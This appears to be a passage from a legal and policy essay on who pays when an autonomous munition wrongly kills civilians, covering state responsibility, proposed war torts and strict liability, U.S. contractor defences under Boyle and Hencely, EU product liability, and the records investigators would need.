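A court can hold a state responsible for an attack without identifying the person who fired. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17, and found it unnecessary to decide exactly who had launched the missile. But Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organisation the court belongs to, so the judgment did not ensure that the victims' families would receive anything.

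Most victims have no court that can hear their claims. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and the other state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. By Crootof's count, 72 of the 193 United Nations members generally accepted it in 2016. The United States, China, Russia and France did not.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. The passengers' families could not have brought that case themselves. In its pleadings, the United States argued that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the families. In 1996 it agreed to pay them $61.8 million but never admitted fault.

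Victims may also fail to win compensation in national courts. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, holding that German state liability law did not cover the army's combat operations abroad. Governments sometimes pay victims voluntarily, which can help families but does not give them a right to compensation. Crootof reports that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007.

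### Accidents that break no rule

On the usual view, a mistaken strike does not always violate IHL. If no one breached a duty, as in the unforeseeable case, the state owes no reparation under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, even though the strike killed 40 civilians.

Crootof's proposed "war torts" are meant to make states pay without proof that any individual acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues for strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which claimants would not have to prove that the state failed to take care. However, her 2016 article defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL, so it is unclear whether the unforeseeable bus strike would qualify. Her 2022 article, also titled *War Torts*, extends the proposal to harm that civilians suffer from lawful acts in war, which would cover the bus strike more clearly.

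She gives two main reasons for strict liability. First, it may be almost impossible to prove which careless decision caused a complex weapon's error. Second, strict liability would encourage armies to consider how often they use a dangerous weapon, as well as how carefully. An army that pays only for negligence can launch as many well-tested munitions as it likes without paying for the accidents that still happen.

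Payments for deaths give the army a financial reason to reduce risk only if they are large enough. In the unforeseeable case, the expected toll, as estimated from tests, was at most about 0.04 passenger deaths per launch. If the state had to pay $1 million per death, its expected payments would be up to $40,000 per launch. An extra pass over the target that cost $1,000 and halved the risk would reduce those payments by up to $20,000. If the state paid only $5,000 per death, the extra pass would save at most $100, and the army would have no financial reason to make it.

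A strong objection to applying strict liability only to autonomous weapons is that it could lead states to use troops even when troops make more mistakes. In an earlier example, an autonomous weapon struck 10 wrong targets and troops struck 20. If the state had to pay for every mistake by the weapon but only for negligent mistakes by the troops, it might send the troops to save money. The broader proposal avoids this by covering harm from any weapon. But it would cost states more, and Crootof acknowledges that states have shown little interest in international tort liability.

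She suggests that states might accept liability more readily if it carried no accusation of a crime. The American offer after Flight 655 supports this to some extent. She also proposes a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could bring claims for people unable to sue a foreign state. But states would have to agree to create it, and those most likely to pay would have the least reason to agree.

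### Manufacturers in American courts

The families could instead sue the company that made the munition. The leading U.S. case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), whose facts the Supreme Court recounts in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward.

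In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court created a defence for companies that supply military equipment. A manufacturer is protected from a design claim if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the manufacturer warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

The manufacturer would have a strong defence if the United States bought the munition and approved the exact version of the recogniser knowing that it mistook 1 in 50 buses for radars. The manufacturer would lose that defence if it had concealed the error, or if a programming mistake made the delivered version different from the approved one.

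A contract that sets only a maximum false-alarm rate and leaves the design to the company is a harder case. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the design. The manufacturer could meet the contract and also add a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract would not protect it from a claim for omitting it. An army cannot specify every parameter of a neural network in advance, so the same may be true of a contract for a recogniser unless officials examined and approved the finished design.

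Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the United States and several contractors, including General Electric and RCA. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected all the claims. American law allows some suits against the government but excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The court applied this exclusion even though Congress had not declared war. It also protected the contractors, reasoning that American forces owed no duty of reasonable care to people they attacked in combat, even by mistake, and that suits against manufacturers should not create such a duty indirectly.

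The families would also have had trouble proving that the Vincennes's Aegis system was defective. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but the system had measured the plane's altitude correctly. The families might have had a stronger claim about the ship's large screens, which did not show live altitude.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely*. The contractor Fluor employed an Afghan worker who carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield and injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, the case concerned conduct by Fluor that breached its contract and violated military orders. The court held, by six votes to three, that federal law does not bar a suit just because it arises from a war zone. A company's conduct is protected only if it fairly counts as the military's own conduct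 or decision.

*Hencely* concerned the supervision of a worker, not a defective weapon, so it does not settle the bus case. The manufacturer could argue that the army decided to launch the munition, which would make the case similar to *Koohi*. The families could answer that the army never decided to attack a bus, and that they are suing over a software fault the army did not approve. Their argument would be stronger if the company had violated its contract than if the munition had met every requirement.

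The dissenting judges warned that such trials could expose sensitive documents and force commanders to testify about wartime decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their prices. If they charge more to cover possible claims, the government will indirectly pay part of the cost.

### Product liability in Europe

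The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does not list military goods among its exceptions. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The families would have to show that the munition lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, since a weapon's ability to kill does not by itself make it defective. That would be easier if the munition mistook 1 in 50 buses with loaded roof racks for radars than if its only error was to mistake one bus with an unusual roof repair for a radar. The directive also normally protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence might fail even if nobody could have foreseen the particular roof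 repair, because engineers already know that unusual patterns can mislead recognition systems.

Under the directive, manufacturers are not liable for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. A ministry's contract specification may not count as one, so a European manufacturer cannot assume it has *Boyle*'s protection. But a court may have to apply the law of the country where the munition hit the bus, and military secrecy could still keep the families from getting the evidence they need.

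### How serious the gaps are

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that there are significant obstacles to both criminal prosecutions and civil suits over harm caused by autonomous weapons. Operators may lack criminal intent, commanders may have no subordinate who committed a crime, and governments and contractors may be immune from suits. The organization's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* connected these problems to victims' right to a remedy.

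Many governments reply that existing law is adequate as long as people remain in a responsible chain of command. The GGE agreed in 2019 that states must ensure accountability for new weapons under existing law, including by using them within such a chain. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) accepts that the chain must be human but argues that meaningful accountability also requires meaningful human control over the weapons.

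A chain of command helps investigators find the people who made each decision, but it does not prove that any of them committed a crime. Crootof similarly argues that a weapon under human control may attack civilians even if it was well tested and its operator made an informed decision. Investigators could then identify the person in control without having grounds for a conviction.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, argue that preserving individual accountability does not justify giving up the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Kevin Jon Heller, who also opposes a ban, points out that human soldiers make mistakes that courts do not punish. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but says people should not treat it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can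 cleanly compare the gap for soldiers with the gap for autonomous weapons, because the two increasingly work within the same systems.

Heller's point weakens the claim that autonomous weapons create an entirely new problem, but the gap in individual accountability could still grow. If a machine makes a decision that a reckless soldier would otherwise have made, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone, when they could have convicted the soldier. This gap is therefore real but limited, while victims of every kind of weapon lack a court for claims against states.

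### What investigators need to know

Hencely could rely on the Army's investigation. It found that Fluor's poor supervision had allowed the bomber to obtain tools he did not need and to walk around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour. Families of the bus passengers would need equally detailed records, but the army holding those records might itself be responsible.

| Record | What it could establish | Route it would help |
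|---|---|---|
| Warnings, traffic reports and limits the officer saw before launch | What the officer knew and checked | Officer and state |
| Timed video, link status and abort commands | Whether the operator could have stopped the strike | Operator |
| Orders and reports of earlier errors | What commanders knew and did | Commander and state |
| Software version, specifications and test results | Whether the product matched what the army approved | Developer and manufacturer |
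| Images and scores for each object the munition examined | Why it selected the bus | Manufacturer and state |
| Photographs and testimony from the site | What the munition hit and whom it killed | All |

These records need to show more than the software's final output. Investigators cannot tell from a log entry reading "radar, 97 per cent" whether the software detected an antenna or a repaired roof. An entry stating that a warning appeared does not prove that the officer read it, so investigators would also need to know how long the warning stayed on the screen and what else the officer was doing.

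An army could also alter or delete a damaging log. To guard against this, it could give an independent body a digital fingerprint of the software, mission limits and test results before launch. Investigators could later use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed the files, and the body would not need to see the secret files. The munition could also send fingerprints of its flight records over the link. Investigators would still need access to the files, perhaps under a judge's supervision.

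The munition must also send its images before it explodes. A 200-kilobyte image would take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 kilobits per second, about half of the 30-second dive in the earlier example. If the enemy jams the link, the munition could drop a small recorder before it dives, but someone would have to recover it from territory the enemy may control.
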